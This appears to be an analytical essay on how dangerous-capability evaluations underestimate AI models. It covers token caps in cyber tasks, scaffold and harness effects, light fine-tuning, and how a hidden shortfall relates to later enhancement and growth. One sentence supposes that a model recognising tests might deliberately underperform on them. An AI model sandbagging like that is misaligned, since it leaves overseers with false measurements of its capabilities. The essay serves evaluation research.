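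Letting a model submit more answers within one run is a cleaner test, because the model keeps its whole budget. In this test, newer models gained less on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, somewhat more on HealthBench, and about the same on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, whether they gained more or less depended on whether models received feedback. The average gain ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

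Whether better models are harder to elicit therefore depends on which methods a test leaves out. Dangerous-capability tests often involve long tasks and a limited budget, so the first column is probably the most relevant to them. Its strongest result is on cybersecurity.

### Faster progress at larger budgets

AISI had noticed the change in cybersecurity some months earlier. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran on part of their private task collections. The tests compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, meaning steps in which the model acts and sees the result. Until then, larger budgets had rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. The newer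 models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while the older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI acknowledges that it can't say exactly how much of this came from the models and how much from the scaffold, though it compared the models using the same type of scaffold. It also had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely. Runs cost about $10 each on average, so five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. A low cap on tasks like these is therefore hard to justify by expense alone.

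Another group, Lyptus Research, found a similar effect in one recent model, GPT-5.3 Codex, as described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The group measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon was 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

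In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the time horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14, using a stricter success rate of 80%. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

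Both doubling times are much shorter than AISI's earlier estimates, which used a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives those estimates as 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026, the latter covering models since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, even under the same cap, so the token budget explains only part of the acceleration.

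A low cap affects the trend because long tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that also measures time horizons, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. Token use rose with task length to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which would mean that a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. (AISI's round-number examples rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task.) As models become able to do longer tasks, more of those tasks need more tokens than a fixed cap allows. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

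Tokens can't be the only limit, however. Under that relationship, a token budget 20 times as large should allow tasks at least 20 times as long, but the estimated horizon grew only 7-fold.

The effect also disappears when a benchmark is too easy. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench with limits in dollars instead of tokens. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges, most of them within the lower limit. The weaker DeepSeek v4 Flash rose from 76.1% to 86.4% when the limit went from $0.80 to $2.10. On defensive tasks, in which a model investigates records of an attack, doubling the limit raised DeepSeek's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. A correction that AISI derived from its own tasks would have been badly wrong for both GPT-5.5 on Cybench and DeepSeek on defence.

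### How one low cap causes two errors

Suppose a developer tests a model today and will test its successor in 100 days, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens both times. Today's horizons come from AISI's estimates. Suppose also that the horizon doubles every 80 days at 2.5 million tokens and every 50 days at 50 million, so the second trend is 60% steeper.

| | Today | In 100 days | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
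| Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.4 |
| Horizon at 50 million tokens | 14 hours | 56 hours | 4 |
| Factor missed by the low cap | 7 | 11.8 | 1.7 |

If the developer relies on the low-cap trend, it expects the successor to manage tasks of 4.8 hours. With the larger budget, the successor manages 56 hours. The forecast is too low by a factor of 11.8 because the first test understated capability by a factor of 7 and the trend understated growth by a factor of 1.7. If the developer corrected only for the shortfall in the first test, its forecast would still be too low by a factor of 1.7.

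These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Even the 14-hour figure is uncertain. The longest task in the collection took 12 hours as of AISI's earlier post, so the figure may depend on extrapolating a statistical fit beyond the tasks.

On a logarithmic scale, the relation between the two errors is exact:

True growth = measured growth + increase in the shortfall

A large shortfall does not distort the growth estimate if it stays the same. If the low cap had reduced the horizon by a factor of 7 at both dates, the developer would have measured 2 hours and then 8, and correctly estimated the growth factor as 4. The cap causes the second error only because it reduces newer models' measured horizons by a larger factor.

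The gap is a factor of 7, or about 2.8 doublings. With the doubling times above, the two trends separate by 0.75 doublings every 100 days, so the whole gap would have taken about a year to open. That roughly fits the remark by AISI and Irregular that larger budgets seldom mattered before November 2025. Another of AISI's figures fits less well. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million, a factor of 6. At the lower budget, its horizon was only a third of the leading model's, yet the cap reduced it by almost as large a factor.

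The errors can also have opposite signs. In another invented case, a developer allows long runs but only one attempt per task. Its older model solves 50 tasks this way and would solve 60 with several attempts. The successor solves 70 and would solve 73. The first test has a shortfall of 10 tasks, but the developer measures growth of 20 tasks when the true growth is 13. An allowance for growth based on the measured trend would make up for most of the shortfall.

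A developer who tests a few models at both budgets can include the usual factor of 7 and the steeper trend in the expected values. The remaining errors come from differences between families. Suppose one family gains a lot of skill with long runs in every generation and another gains none. A developer who applies the same average correction to both will underestimate the shortfall and the growth of the first family and overestimate both for the second, so the two errors are positively correlated across the families. Testing every model at the larger budget would largely remove both errors, because it would measure the shortfall directly and give a growth trend that the cap does not distort.

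### Evaluators who fall behind

Evaluators can also fall behind for reasons that have little to do with tokens, such as their tasks becoming too short. Only six tasks in AISI's collection take a human expert eight hours or more. According to AISI, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, while GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth on every attempt without the cap. Once a model solves every task, the tasks can't measure further improvement. If its successor is twice as good, the measured growth is zero and the shortfall doubles.

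AISI keeps the low cap partly for this reason. Without it, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons, and it wanted results that it could compare across models over time. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they take time to write, especially if human experts have to attempt each one to time it. AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, with few such timings for the six longest. The faster models improve, the sooner they will outgrow AISI's tasks, which is a fairly direct reason to expect shortfall and growth to rise together.

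Fast releases plausibly leave evaluators too little time to learn each model, but this argument needs data on how test length affects the shortfall. A related problem is that an assessment can go out of date without the model's name changing, as AISI's first assessment of Mythos Preview did. AISI tested one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) before release and later received a newer one, which completed two simulated attacks, The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

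An evaluator who spends months adjusting prompts and tools for one company's models, then runs a competitor's model with the same settings, will probably understate the competitor's capabilities more. This uneven effort would link elicitation shortfall to capability growth only if the neglected models also happened to improve faster. McFadyen and colleagues avoided uneven effort by using one scaffold for all models, but they acknowledge that purpose-built scaffolds can change the results considerably.

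Safeguards can make the newest models look weakest. In their Cybench tests, Kassianik and colleagues stopped a run when they detected a refusal and counted it as a failure. GPT-5.5 refused in 7 of 117 runs. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 and scored 9.4%. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 and scored zero, which they don't interpret as a lack of ability. An outside evaluator who treated the scores as measures of ability would conclude that OpenAI's models had become much worse at hacking between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can avoid this error by testing a version without the safeguards. Models are also becoming better at recognising tests, and one that deliberately underperformed on them could leave a shortfall that no increase in budget would remove.

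The largest body of evidence on evaluators falling behind comes from academic research. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to examine papers on how AI performs in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They identified 18,574 relevant papers and, for 12,668 of them, could calculate how far the tested model was behind the best one publicly available at the time. They measured this gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median gap was 10.85 points in the first version of the audit and 10.45 in a September 2026 revision. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

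Gringras and Salahshoor calculated this "publication elicitation gap" by taking the Epoch index score of the best public model on the date of the test and subtracting that of the best model in the paper. The calculation doesn't use the paper's own results, so it doesn't measure elicitation shortfall as safety evaluators use the term. The gap would be zero if researchers tested the best available model with one careless prompt, even though the shortfall could be large. A very skilled test of a two-year-old model could have no shortfall but would still have a large gap. A developer testing its own newest model doesn't have this gap.

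The gap also widens when models improve faster, if the delay in testing stays the same. If the leading models gain 12 points a year and researchers always test models that are ten months behind, the gap is 10 points. If progress doubles in speed, the gap becomes 20 points, even though researchers are no worse at elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the gap widened by 5.53 points a year in the first version of their audit and 4.07 in the revision. But few papers say when the tests took place, and for the rest they usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among papers that gave the date, the gap widened by 3.52 points a year.

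Among the audited papers whose full text was available and whose main model had a reasoning mode, only 21.2% said whether it was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they can't say how much the scores would have risen with better settings. They do point to cost as a common cause of old models and weak settings, since a leading reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller or non-reasoning one from the same company. Researchers with little money may therefore test an older model and also give it fewer tokens and tools. A developer that estimated its shortfall allowance from such papers would partly be measuring the researchers' budgets.

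## Whether models with more hidden capability gain more from later enhancement

Elicitation shortfall and post-release enhancement differ only in the date of the assessment, so one might expect them to be related. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities from a model long after its release. If a test misses much of what a model can do, the developer would like to know whether that model is also likely to gain more than others over the following year.

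### One trait or one pool

Shortfall and enhancement may be positively correlated because some models respond more to outside help than others. A model that follows plans, reads tool output correctly and recovers from mistakes gains a lot from a good scaffold today and will probably gain a lot from a better one next year. If this responsiveness accounts for a share p of the variance in shortfall and a share q of the variance in enhancement, and nothing else connects the two, their correlation is √(pq). The correlation is 0.5 if responsiveness accounts for half of the variance in each, and 0.1 if it accounts for a tenth.

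The argument for a negative correlation is that each gain counts toward either the shortfall or the later enhancement, not both. Heron 1, the invented model from the first example, had a shortfall of 12 tasks and a later enhancement of 13. If the better scaffolds had come out a week before the test instead of months after it, the shortfall would have been 25 and the enhancement zero.

Enhancement is measured from the capability that the best methods available at the time could have shown, whether or not anyone used them. A careless test therefore increases the shortfall without changing the enhancement, so a thorough test does not leave less to gain later.

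Both arguments can be right at once. Suppose each model has a pool of ability that a standard quick test misses. Methods that exist on the day of the test could reach some share of the pool, which is the shortfall, and later methods reach the rest, which is the enhancement. If the pool has mean μ and variance σ², the share has mean m and variance v, and the two vary independently, then

Covariance of shortfall and enhancement = m(1 − m)σ² − v(μ² + σ²)

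The covariance rises as models differ more in the size of the pool, and falls as they differ more in the share of it that existing methods reach. For example, suppose half of all models have a pool of 15 tasks and the other half have 35. If existing methods are equally likely to reach 40% or 60% of the pool, the correlation is 0.55. If they are equally likely to reach 20% or 80%, it is −0.45. In this example, the correlation becomes negative when the standard deviation of the share exceeds about 19 percentage points.

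Timing probably explains much of the variation in the share. Most of the pool becomes enhancement if a company releases a model just before an advance in scaffolds, and shortfall if it releases the model just after. The correlation should therefore be lower in a study that mixes several years of releases than in one that compares models from the same month.

### What a direct test needs

A direct test needs three scores for each model, as in the Heron 1 example: one from a quick test at release, one from a thorough test at release, and one from a thorough test a year later. The thorough score at release is used to calculate both the shortfall and the enhancement, so random error in it could create a correlation between them. To avoid this, evaluators should run the thorough test twice at release and use a separate run for each calculation.

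The test would also need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 85 models for a correlation of 0.3. Researchers can't easily collect this data afterwards, because companies withdraw old models and it is hard to reconstruct a year-old test without using techniques that people have learned since.

*The Elicitation Game* evaluates elicitation techniques on models trained to have hidden capabilities, so the researchers know what there is to find. They could apply a weak technique and then a stronger one to the same models, which might test this question without waiting a year. However, capabilities hidden on purpose may not come out in the same way as capabilities that ordinary training has left unused.

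### Three scaffolds and five models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much five models' scores changed with the scaffold. All the scaffolds existed at the time, so the experiment concerns shortfall and can't show whether shortfall predicts enhancement. But it can test whether responsiveness is a stable trait of a model, as the positive argument assumes.

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for testing general assistants. The questions involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest of three levels, and 86 from Level 2. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from Google and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Each model was to attempt every question three times with each of three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

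The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plans the next steps, carries them out, then checks the answer and decides whether more work is needed. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt.

Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that the three frontier models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) would have smaller gaps between their best and worst scaffolds than the mid-tier models. The table shows these gaps in percentage points, along with the gain from switching from ReAct to the better of the other two scaffolds. It excludes runs affected by a provider error.

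| Model | Gap, Level 1 | Gap, Level 2 | Gain over ReAct, Level 1 | Gain over ReAct, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 2 | 19 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 13 | 22 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

On Level 1, the gap shrinks from Haiku, the weakest Anthropic model, to Opus, the strongest, as Starace predicted. On Level 2, however, Opus has the largest gap of all, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. A regression that controlled for question difficulty confirmed that scaffolds affect some models more than others (p < 0.0001). Starace rejected the prediction because most of the other models gained less from the two structured scaffolds than Opus did.

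This rejection depends heavily on Opus. On Level 2, the gap averages 17 points for the three frontier models and 24 for Sonnet and Haiku, so the averages still differ in the predicted direction.

Opus's gap depends on how one treats the failed runs. Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the company's software kit could not read, which made 314 runs fail, all by Anthropic models using the structured scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, Opus's Level 2 gap is 14 points, smaller than Haiku's 20 and Gemini's 17. The table leaves them out, which assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the others. But the error occurred after the software had trimmed earlier web results from a run's record, so the failed runs were likely long and probably involved harder questions. The true gap may therefore lie between 14 and 28 points.

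The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, Opus's Level 2 scores differed by only 1 point, while Haiku's differed by 26. Much of Opus's gain may therefore have come from the tools. This matters little for a safety margin, because tools are also a form of outside help, but it weakens the evidence that stronger models are more sensitive to how a scaffold organises their work.

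Starace also switched off reasoning mode for every model, because its cost had been unpredictable in pilot runs. A model that plans during its reasoning might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan. The answers to these GAIA questions are also public. If the models had memorised some of them, their scores would have been higher with every scaffold and the gaps narrower.

Larger inference budgets don't explain the gains from the structured scaffolds, because on Level 2 the models wrote an average of about 3,000 tokens per attempt with each of them, compared with about 4,800 with ReAct. The models also recovered from errors more often with the structured scaffolds. After a failed tool call, 57% of attempts with Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% with planner-then-executor still ended in a correct answer, compared with 38% with ReAct.

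### Whether responsiveness is a single trait

If responsiveness were a single trait, the models with the largest gaps on Level 1 should also have the largest gaps on Level 2. The levels use different questions, so a lucky score on one question can't affect both gaps. This should be an easy test for the single-trait theory to pass because both levels use the same scaffolds and benchmark, whereas next year's scaffolds may differ from today's in ways nobody can foresee.

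The order on Level 1, from largest gap to smallest, is Haiku, Sonnet, Gemini, GPT-5.5, Opus. On Level 2 it is Opus, Haiku, Sonnet, Gemini, GPT-5.5. Six of the ten pairs of models are in the same order on both levels and four are reversed, so Kendall's tau is 0.2. Two random orderings of five models would agree at least this well 41% of the time. A model's responsiveness on easy tasks therefore barely predicts its responsiveness on hard ones.

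All four reversed pairs include Opus, and the other four models keep the same order. The result also changes with the choice of measure.

| What the ranking uses | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst scaffold, without spoiled runs | 0.2 |
| The same gap, without Opus | 1.0 |
| The same gap, all five models, failed runs counted as wrong | 0.6 |
| Gain over ReAct | −0.2 |
| Gain over ReAct, as a share of the errors made with ReAct | −0.2 |

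Sampling error alone could explain differences this large. The 95% confidence intervals for the Level 2 gaps run from 21 to 36 points for Opus, 17 to 36 for Haiku and 13 to 33 for Sonnet. If Opus's true gap were slightly smaller than Sonnet's, tau would be 0.6 instead of 0.2. Even then, a tau of 0.6 or higher would arise by chance 12% of the time, and with five models only a tau of at least 0.8 would be statistically significant. The data don't rule out a common trait, but a developer has little reason to rely on one.

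Ranking models by their gain over ReAct gives a different order because some scaffolds lower scores. On Level 1, planner-then-executor cut Haiku's score from 46% to 23%, which accounts for nearly all of the 25-point gap between its best and worst scaffolds. An evaluator who tried all three scaffolds and kept the best result would have gained only 2 points over ReAct. The gain is more relevant to a safety margin because an attacker would not choose a scaffold that makes the model worse.

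Starace considers two explanations for the difference between the levels. Scaffolds may matter more for stronger models when tasks are hard enough that a poor scaffold leaves ability unused. Or the stronger models may have had little room to improve on Level 1, where Opus scored 83% with ReAct and no combination of model and scaffold exceeded 85%.

Dividing each gain by the error rate with ReAct roughly corrects for limited room to improve. Opus's results are still inconsistent after this correction, since its best scaffold removed about 4% of its errors on Level 1 and 63% on Level 2. However, the correction assumes that a model could answer every question. If the practical limit on Level 1 is about 85%, Opus's score there is almost no evidence of how much it benefits from better scaffolds.

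Different scaffolds suit different models, which is another difficulty for the single-trait theory. On Level 2, GPT-5.5 outscored the other models with ReAct (76%), Opus did so with Planner-Actor-Rater (84%) and Gemini with planner-then-executor (86%). Planner-Actor-Rater added 19 to 28 points for the three Anthropic models but only 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5. Gemini gained 17 points from planner-then-executor, so it did respond to some scaffolds.

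Why some scaffolds suit a model better than others affects the errors in a developer's allowances for shortfall and enhancement. If the match is largely luck, a model that gained unusually little from today's scaffolds may still gain a lot from next year's, and the two errors will be nearly independent. If the match depends on the model's family, as Starace's results for Planner-Actor-Rater suggest, a developer can learn the pattern from its earlier models and include it in the expected values.

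According to Starace, Ndzomga (2026) made a larger comparison of models and scaffolds in *Efficient benchmarking of AI agents*, using 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking of agents stable. If models mostly keep their order, they must usually differ less in how much they gain than in ability. Starace's models are an exception, perhaps because several are close in ability.

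Starace also describes *Safety under scaffolding* (2026), in which Gringras collected 62,808 results from six models in four configurations. The scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. The study measured safe behaviour rather than capability, but it suggests that a change of format can be mistaken for a scaffold effect. By contrast, Pimpale and colleagues found a large effect on capability in *Forecasting frontier language model agent capabilities* (2025). Starace reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of software tasks with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with more.

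### Light fine-tuning and the size of the model

Unlike scaffolding, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether larger models have more latent ability that light fine-tuning can bring out.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports the results of fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. As few as 29 solutions substantially improved the reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter model. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, although they became better at predicting the text of solutions they had not seen (their validation loss improved). They may have learned to imitate the form of the reasoning without becoming better at solving problems.

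A larger model also has more parameters to adjust, which might explain its advantage. To check this, the researchers used a rank-1 LoRA, a very small add-on to the model, and still found substantial gains in the 32-billion-parameter version. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes the same kind of add-on in the same model, trained on 1,000 traces. Fine-tuning leaves the model's original matrices fixed and adds the product of two vectors to each one. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The whole add-on has roughly 10 million trainable parameters, about 0.03% as many as the original model.

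*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compares full fine-tuning with training far smaller sets of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Across model sizes and families, recovery rose along an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased.

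The results are compatible because the recovery curve measures the fraction of each model's gap that is recovered, not the gap's size. In an invented example, full fine-tuning raises a small model's score from 20 to 24 and a large model's from 40 to 70. Light fine-tuning that recovers 95% of the gap adds 3.8 points to the small model and 28.5 to the large one. Both models follow the same curve, but someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that light fine-tuning works only on large models.

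The studies also restricted different things. One gave the models very few examples, while the other limited how many parameters could change. A small model might need thousands of examples to learn a skill that a large model already has, but still be able to store it in a few parameters.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a way to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. It argues that accuracy and loss curves do not separate the two cleanly, and proposes a measure based on data compression. The model predicts the training examples one after another and learns from each, and the better its predictions, the fewer bits are needed to record the examples. The measure is the total number of bits minus the number the final model would need for the same examples. This difference estimates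 how much predictive information the model absorbed from the data. A large improvement after absorbing little information would point to elicitation. That may be the case with the 29 traces, which can't contain much mathematics.

The two studies from 2025 provide some support for a positive correlation. If larger models have more latent ability, and a given method recovers the same fraction of it in every model, then the gain depends more on how much latent ability a model has than on differences in the fraction recovered. Suppose the fine-tuning methods available at release could have recovered half of each gap in the invented example, and later methods recover the rest. The small model then has a shortfall of 2 points and an enhancement of 2, and the large model has 15 and 15. This inference assumes that later methods recover the same latent ability, which may not be true of new tools.

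The experiment with 29 traces is also a real case of post-release enhancement, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 the following January. However, it covers only three models from one family and doesn't measure their shortfall at release. A developer also knows its own model's size, so it can include any effect of size in the expected values. Neither study examines whether the remaining errors correlate among models of similar size.

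### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

A harness can have an even larger effect than in Starace's experiment. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, scored by how many actions a model needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve their reasoning between steps and summarise long sessions.

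| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a difference of 37 points. An evaluator who used only the Standard harness would have had a shortfall at least that large, because the Provider Adapter was available on the same day. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the combinations of game and reasoning effort that it solved with both harnesses.

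Results for one model show how two kinds of help can overlap, though they can't show a correlation between models. Starting from low effort with the Standard harness, raising the effort to the maximum adds 45 points, while changing the harness instead adds about 80. These separate gains sum to about 126 points, but making both changes adds only 81, partly because the scale ends at 100%. Still, if a developer had discovered one improvement before the test and the other afterwards, the later gain would have depended on how much the earlier one had already achieved.

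An earlier OpenAI model had a similar shortfall. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and summaries, the score rose to 38.3% and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI published this result after releasing the model, but ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already used both settings, so the gain counts as elicitation shortfall rather than later enhancement. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

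It is unclear which of the two models responded more, because the ranking depends on whether gains are measured in points or percentages. Sol gained 25 points and Astra 37, but Sol's score nearly tripled while Astra's rose by about 60%. The tests also used different sets of games.

The closest case to a later enhancement involves Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 when Anthropic released it in July 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the testing window was so short that ARC Prize ran this benchmark at only one reasoning-effort setting. After Astra's release, Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claimed that its harness had enabled Opus 5 to solve every level. The harness lets the model keep a log of the game, search it and write its own programs. Even if the company's claim about its own product is right, evaluators could have given a model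 files and a command line in July, so much of the gain may have been elicitation shortfall at release.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each score by harness, and ARC Prize plans to report results for both harnesses. As it adds models, researchers could estimate each model's shortfall from the difference between its two scores, then rerun the same models with next year's harnesses to measure enhancement. They would need harder games, because a model that already scores 99.9% on the current ones has almost no room to improve.

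## Whether enhancement and capability growth rise together

In the worked example of a combined margin, the correlation between enhancement and growth affected the reserve most. The two are plausibly correlated because both draw on the same research. A new way to make models plan, check their work or use tools can go into a scaffold for an existing model or into the training of the next one.

### Three processes

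In absorption, a technique starts as an add-on to a finished model. The developer sees that it works, collects examples of the behaviour it produces, and trains the next model to behave that way unaided. The add-on then improves the new model only slightly.

An add-on complements capability growth when it needs abilities that the old model lacks. For example, a tool that runs code does little for a model whose code rarely works, but it can help a stronger model a lot.

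A common shock, like the joint breakthrough in the earlier example, is a single research advance between two assessments that improves the old model through add-ons and the new one through training.

Invented scores on 100 tasks illustrate how enhancement and capability growth differ. Enhancement is how much the add-on changes the old model's score, and growth is the difference between the old and new models' scores when both have the add-on.

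| | Old model alone | Old model with add-on | New model alone | New model with add-on | Enhancement | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 40 | 50 | 58 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Complementarity | 40 | 42 | 50 | 66 | 2 | 24 |
| Common shock | 40 | 50 | 74 | 75 | 10 | 25 |

Under absorption, the new model alone scores 18 points more than the old model alone. A developer who forecast growth from such comparisons and added 10 points for the add-on would expect a total gain of 28 points. The true total is 20, because the new model already has most of the add-on's benefit. Under complementarity, the same method gives 12 points when the true total is 26. In the common-shock case, if the add-on would not exist without the advance and the new model would have scored 50, the advance raises enhancement from 0 to 10 points and growth from 10 to 25.

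The sign of the correlation depends on both the mechanism and the period. Absorption makes it negative from one release to the next, because the new model improved by learning the technique, so the add-on now adds only 2 points. Complementarity makes it positive over the same period, because the new model gains 16 points from a tool that gave its predecessor 2. A common shock makes it positive within a single interval between assessments.

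A margin covers one such interval. A developer can try today's add-ons on the new model before release, see much of the effect of absorption and complementarity, and include it in the expected values. A common shock comes from an advance that doesn't exist yet, so the developer can't test for it and its effect ends up in the errors. If shocks contribute a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude to each of enhancement and growth, and the total standard deviations are still 0.4 and 0.5, the two errors have a correlation of 0.45. The reserve then rises from a factor of 14.6 to about 23.

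### The case of step-by-step reasoning

All three processes seem to have affected step-by-step reasoning. Davidson and colleagues recount that in 2021 Nye and colleagues prompted a model to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering, which helped it with arithmetic and with simulating what a program would do. A year later, Wei and colleagues put a few examples of correct reasoning in the prompt, and the model imitated them by writing its own chain of thought. The method required no training, although it made each answer up to about ten times as expensive.

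The prompt usually helped larger models more. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM, a family of Google models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On two sets of math problems, the prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter model did, a gain equivalent to about nine times the training compute. The prompt and model size seem to be complements, since writing out the steps only helps a model that gets most of them right.

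Researchers soon began to train models to reason this way. In 2022, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reasoning chains it had written, which improved its results on several benchmarks both with and without the chain-of-thought prompt. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), such training became far more effective around September 2024, when researchers developed the techniques behind "reasoning models".

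A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, so an instruction to think step by step should add little. This would be absorption, but the figures that Davidson and colleagues collected can't confirm it, because they all predate reasoning models. The prompt's measured gain had already fallen from 9 by then. Using data on newer models from Anthropic, Davidson and colleagues estimated gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. They attributed the drop, which could easily be mistaken for absorption, to two other causes. Most of the newer benchmarks involved less mathematics, and some of the PaLM models behind the earlier estimate had too little training for their size, which made a larger model look like a poor alternative to the prompt.

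The advance behind reasoning models also improved models that already existed. The 29 worked solutions that helped the largest of the three Qwen2.5 models came from DeepSeek R1, so capability growth at one company directly enhanced another company's older model. The two smaller models hardly benefited, so complementarity mattered here too. A single correlation calculated over 2021 to 2025 would average over processes with opposite signs.

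### Gains in training compute

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to improve performance as much as an enhancement does. Researchers can use it to compare enhancements with one another and with larger training runs. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could usually estimate only a lower bound. They searched published results for a small enhanced model that beat a larger unenhanced one, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute. A version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a few solved examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version without examples on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so the gain is at least the ratio of their sizes, about 26. On two other benchmarks, the same kind of prompt gave a gain of only about 2.

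Most enhancements in the survey had gains above 5 on the relevant benchmarks, and some above 20. Davidson and colleagues give the typical range as 5 to 30. They caution that researchers may report the benchmarks on which their enhancement does best, so these figures are probably too high for ordinary tasks.

Each figure also applies only at the scale of the original experiment. If a technique helps larger models more, its measured gain depends on whether one fixes the compute of the enhanced model or the plain one. For example, an enhanced model trained with 100 units of compute might match a plain model trained with 500, a gain of 5, while matching a plain model trained with 100 units would take an enhanced model trained with 50, a gain of 2. An evaluator wants to know how much enhancement could improve an existing model, so the relevant gain is 5.

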